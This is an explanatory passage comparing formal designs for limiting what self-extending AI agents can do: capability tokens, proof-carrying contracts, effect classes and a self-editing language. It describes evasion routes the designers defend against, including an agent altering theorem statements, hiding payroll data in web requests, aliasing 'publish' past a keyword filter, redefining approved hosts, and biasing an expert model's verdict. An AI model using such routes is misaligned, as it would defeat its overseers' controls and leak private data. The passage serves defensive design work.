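A running program receives the agent's own tokens and nothing more. It may do in one call what used to take the agent a hundred, but it can't reach a host that the agent couldn't already reach. Eisenach and colleagues sum this up as "Capability grows; authority does not." (Progent and Agenra deal with the other problem, changes to the permissions themselves.)

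An agent's programs also can't declare new effect classes. They can combine the existing eleven, but adding a twelfth would take new code in the part of L3M that everyone has to trust, and somebody would have to decide which grants should include the new class.

An agent with permission to edit L3M's source code could still try to change the classes. The build fails if a change makes one of the system's theorems false, but Eisenach and colleagues point out that a change to the theorem itself will build. They recommend that someone other than the agent trying to improve the system control the theorem statements and test criteria.

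### What L3M leaves unproved

The theorems about new tools prove only that an accepted program contains no forbidden syntax and directly names only permitted constants. The claim that the three checks together confine a malicious program rests on argument and tests. Eisenach and colleagues have to trust the part of Lean that processes the file and the code that carries out each operation. They also rely on a build-time check, not a theorem, to stop anyone from forging tokens.

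Their results about groups of agents are also limited. When an agent creates another, the new agent's grant can't exceed its creator's. A theorem extends this bound to later generations, but it no longer applies once a human issues a new grant partway down the chain. The theorems cover individual checks and prove nothing about a whole session, and the case for the system as a whole is informal.

For the file agent's company, the most serious gap is that tokens limit where an agent can send data but not which data it sends there. An agent that may read payroll and contact a public website can hide the salaries in its requests to that site. L3M allows this if a human grants both permissions. Eisenach and colleagues suggest splitting the work between two agents, so that only one can read the private data and only the other can use the network. If everything the first agent sends the second is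 padded to a total of k bytes, at most 8k bits can leak, provided the two have no other way to communicate. They have also designed, but not built, a meter to count how much of each kind of information enters an agent.

To measure how much useful work an agent can still do under these restrictions, Eisenach and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. In L3M with an unreviewed shell, the model solved 41.7% of the tasks at least once. It solved 27.0% without the shell, when it could take only actions that L3M could undo or that a token limited in advance. The same model solved 59.5% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with all permission checks off. Part of Claude Code's lead may come from tuning, since nobody had yet optimised L3M's prompts.

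Letting the agent write its own tools raised the restricted version's score by only 2.7 percentage points, from 24.3% to 27.0%, or one task out of 37. The programs did not visibly reduce model calls either. Successful attempts averaged 53 calls when programs were available and 42 when they were not, though the two averages cover different sets of attempts. The prompts did not encourage the agent to write programs, so a later version may do better. So far, the results are better evidence of how much the restrictions lower performance than of what self-extension adds.

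### Who writes the statement to be proved

L3M checks a program once, when it loads. Ciliberto and colleagues require a fresh proof for every call, and the Airlock generates the statement to be proved so that the agent can't choose an easier one.

The Airlock builds the statement from four things in the contract. The *state* s records everything the contract keeps track of, such as money spent and documents sent. The *clauses* C(s) say which states are acceptable. The *view* is the part of the state that the agent can see. Each tool also has a *model* D(i, s, s′), which says that a call with input i, starting in state s, might pass through or end in state s′. For a call with input i by an agent that sees v, the statement is roughly:

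for every state s in which the contract is active, View(s) = v and C(s) holds, there is some s′ with D(i, s, s′), and every such s′ satisfies C(s′)

The agent has to consider every state that fits what it can see, so it can't benefit from ignorance. The clause "there is some s′" excludes calls that fall outside the model. Such a call would have no s′ to consider, so without the clause the rest of the statement would be true automatically. The full version also accounts for changes that happen while the Airlock checks the proof.

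One of the tools Ciliberto and colleagues describe is almost the file agent's Send. The state contains a set, Sent, of pairs (f, h) for which file f has gone to host h. According to the model, a call to Send(f, h) can add the pair (f, h) and nothing else. The clause says that every pair in Sent must belong to a set called Allowed. Provided the clause held before the call, the long statement reduces to

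(f, h) ∈ Allowed

If Allowed contains the pairs in which f is not secret or h is approved, the agent has to prove exactly what the company's original checker required.

The general form is useful when a clause limits a total. Suppose a travel agent has €2,000 for three hotel nights. A simple rule capping each night at €600 would refuse a €900 first night, even if the other two cost €500 each and the total was only €1,900. If the clause instead limits the total to €2,000, the agent can prove that each booking stays within the budget. Ciliberto and colleagues show that, given the same models and view, no safe rule can permit a call for which the Airlock's statement is false. The agent may still fail to prove a true statement.

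Ciliberto and colleagues guarantee that the clauses hold throughout, whatever the agent does, provided that the checker is sound, the Airlock runs as specified, and the tool models include every effect a call can have on the state. The contract's control routine, which starts the contract and manages it between calls, must also obey the clauses. To conclude that the world is safe as well, they must also assume that the records stay accurate, the clauses express the protection people want, and the agent has no way around the Airlock. They have checked the theory in Lean, but have not yet measured how often agents find the proofs in time or how much useful work those agents complete.

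### What a new module has to satisfy

The list of tools is fixed for the life of a contract. An agent may use its own definitions inside a proof, but it can't give itself another tool. People can add tools when they write the next contract, and they can reuse *capability modules*, which package tools with models, records and proofs about them.

An *extension module* gives an existing module new state fields, an account of what those fields mean in the world, and new tools. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel service that already has one module for payments and another for bookings. An extension adds a register of completed purchases, which links each order to its booking confirmation and its payment. It also adds a tool that makes the booking, pays for it and records the purchase in the register.

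The old proofs can be reused under these conditions:

1. The old tools still do only what they did before, and they leave the new fields alone.
2. The new fields stay accurate while an old tool runs and while nothing runs. An entry that a hotel can make false by cancelling, as in the earlier booking example, fails this test.
3. The model of each new tool covers everything the tool can do to the state, including the old fields, and the tool keeps both old and new fields accurate.
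4. If the extension brings a new control routine, that routine has to keep to the contract's clauses.

The third condition requires more than the logicians' tests of conservativity. Publish passed those tests when it came with no assumptions, but under the third condition a new tool must come with some, because its author has to account for its effect on every existing record.

The proofs are only as reliable as the evidence that real services behave like their models. For example, a booking site might return confirmations that its specification doesn't allow. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend listing every such assumption, along with who is responsible for it and the evidence that it holds. Then, if a payment provider changes its access rules, people can find the contracts that depend on those rules.

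### Letting the agent edit its own language

A more radical proposal would let an agent rewrite the programming language it works in, including the grammar and the meaning of existing expressions. The agent's own code would be written in that language, so a change to the language could also change the agent. Before making a change, the agent would have to prove that the change preserves safety properties chosen in advance, such as safe use of memory. The proposal is still a sketch, and its small prototype can't yet edit its language.

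The proposal is motivated by an ordinary coding problem. In many programming languages, a file normally begins with a list of the libraries it uses. Language models write from top to bottom, so they have to guess the list before they write the code, and they often include libraries the code never needs. An agent that controlled its own language could move the list to the end. Proving this change safe should be manageable, because a translator moves the list back to the top and the agent proves that the translated program behaves the same way.

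In harder cases, the guarantee depends on where the safety property is written. If it is written in the language that the agent edits, the agent can change what the property means and then prove the new version. The property and its proof checker therefore have to stay in a language that the agent can't edit, as HOL4 stayed outside Milawa. The result would resemble Necula's idea of accepting safety policies from untrusted users.

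The choice of which property to prove matters just as much. A proof that a change preserves memory safety, for example, does not establish where payroll can go.

### The file agent's four changes

The table compares the four designs and shows how each would treat the file agent's requests.

| | CBCL | L3M | Proof-Carrying Contracts | Self-editing language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent may add | message types that expand to core messages | tools that combine existing effect classes | proofs about its calls (people add modules between contracts) | any change with a proof that it is safe |
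| What stays fixed | the eight core types and the template language | effect classes and the agent's grant | clauses, definitions and tools, until the contract ends | safety properties and their checker, if kept outside the language |
| What is proved | messages stay unambiguous to parse | facts about single programs and grants | the clauses hold at every moment | nothing so far |
| What is assumed | agents share meanings, and tools act properly on messages | sound loading, correct low-level code and sensible grants | accurate models, adequate clauses and an isolated agent | the properties cover what people care about |
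| Cleared as an abbreviation | allowed | allowed | allowed inside proofs | allowed with a simple proof |
| Publish as a new action | allowed if it expands to core messages | allowed, but limited to hosts the agent may contact | needs a new contract and a model of its effects | depends on the safety property |
| Assume ¬Secret(draft) | the agent can assert it, and others may ignore it | has no effect on the grant | refused without a proof | refused without a proof, if the property protects secret files |
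| Approved means "has a certificate" | not detected | has no effect on the list of hosts | refused until the parties sign a new contract | refused if the property's meaning is fixed outside |

Cleared causes no trouble in any of them. The other requests need more explanation.

In CBCL, a dialect could define publish as a tell message that asks the web server to post a file. The agent could already send that tell message without the dialect, so the dialect gives it no new power. But publish would get past a company filter that only checks the original message for the word send. The company could detect the request to the web server by filtering messages after expansion instead.

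L3M doesn't distinguish secret files from other files. To keep payroll off the web, the company has to deny the agent either access to payroll or permission to contact the web server. If it blocks contact with the server, no tool that the agent writes can publish payroll, but the agent can't publish the lunch menu either. The company could split the work between two agents, but somebody would then have to decide which files the first may pass to the second.

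Proof-Carrying Contracts can distinguish payroll from the menu if the records have the right meaning. Suppose Sent is meant to list every file that has become readable at a host, paired with that host. A model of Publish that leaves Sent unchanged then fails the third condition, because Sent becomes incomplete as soon as a file goes online. The module's author has to make the model add the pair (f, webserver) to Sent, and the old clause then blocks payroll but allows the menu.

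If Sent is meant to list only transfers made with Send, Publish satisfies all the conditions and payroll can leak. But the contract was already flawed before anyone added Publish. Ciliberto and colleagues require the clauses, together with the meaning of the records, to imply safety in the world. If the parties define safety as "payroll is not on a public machine", that implication fails, because the records would be the same whether or not payroll leaked some other way. Trying to prove the implication should therefore expose the problem.

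The Airlock won't accept an unproved assumption, such as the one about draft, but the company may want somebody to judge new files as they arrive. Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an *expert* when they sign the contract, such as a particular language model with a fixed prompt, whose recorded answer counts as the truth. The agent could ask this expert whether draft is secret and use the answer in its proofs. It can't keep asking until it gets a convenient answer, because repeating a question with the same evidence returns the recorded answer. It may still influence the first answer by choosing what the expert sees, so the contract should specify what evidence the expert gets.

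Redefining Approved is the change CBCL handles worst, because its core preservation rule protects eight words and Approved isn't one of them. L3M avoids the problem with a list of hosts that the agent can't edit. A contract fixes the definition when the parties sign it, but they can still choose the wrong one. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help by searching for states that satisfy the clauses but might surprise the people who wrote them. Before the company agreed to treat any host with a certificate as approved, such a system could show it a state with payroll on mirror, and the company could decide whether that was acceptable.
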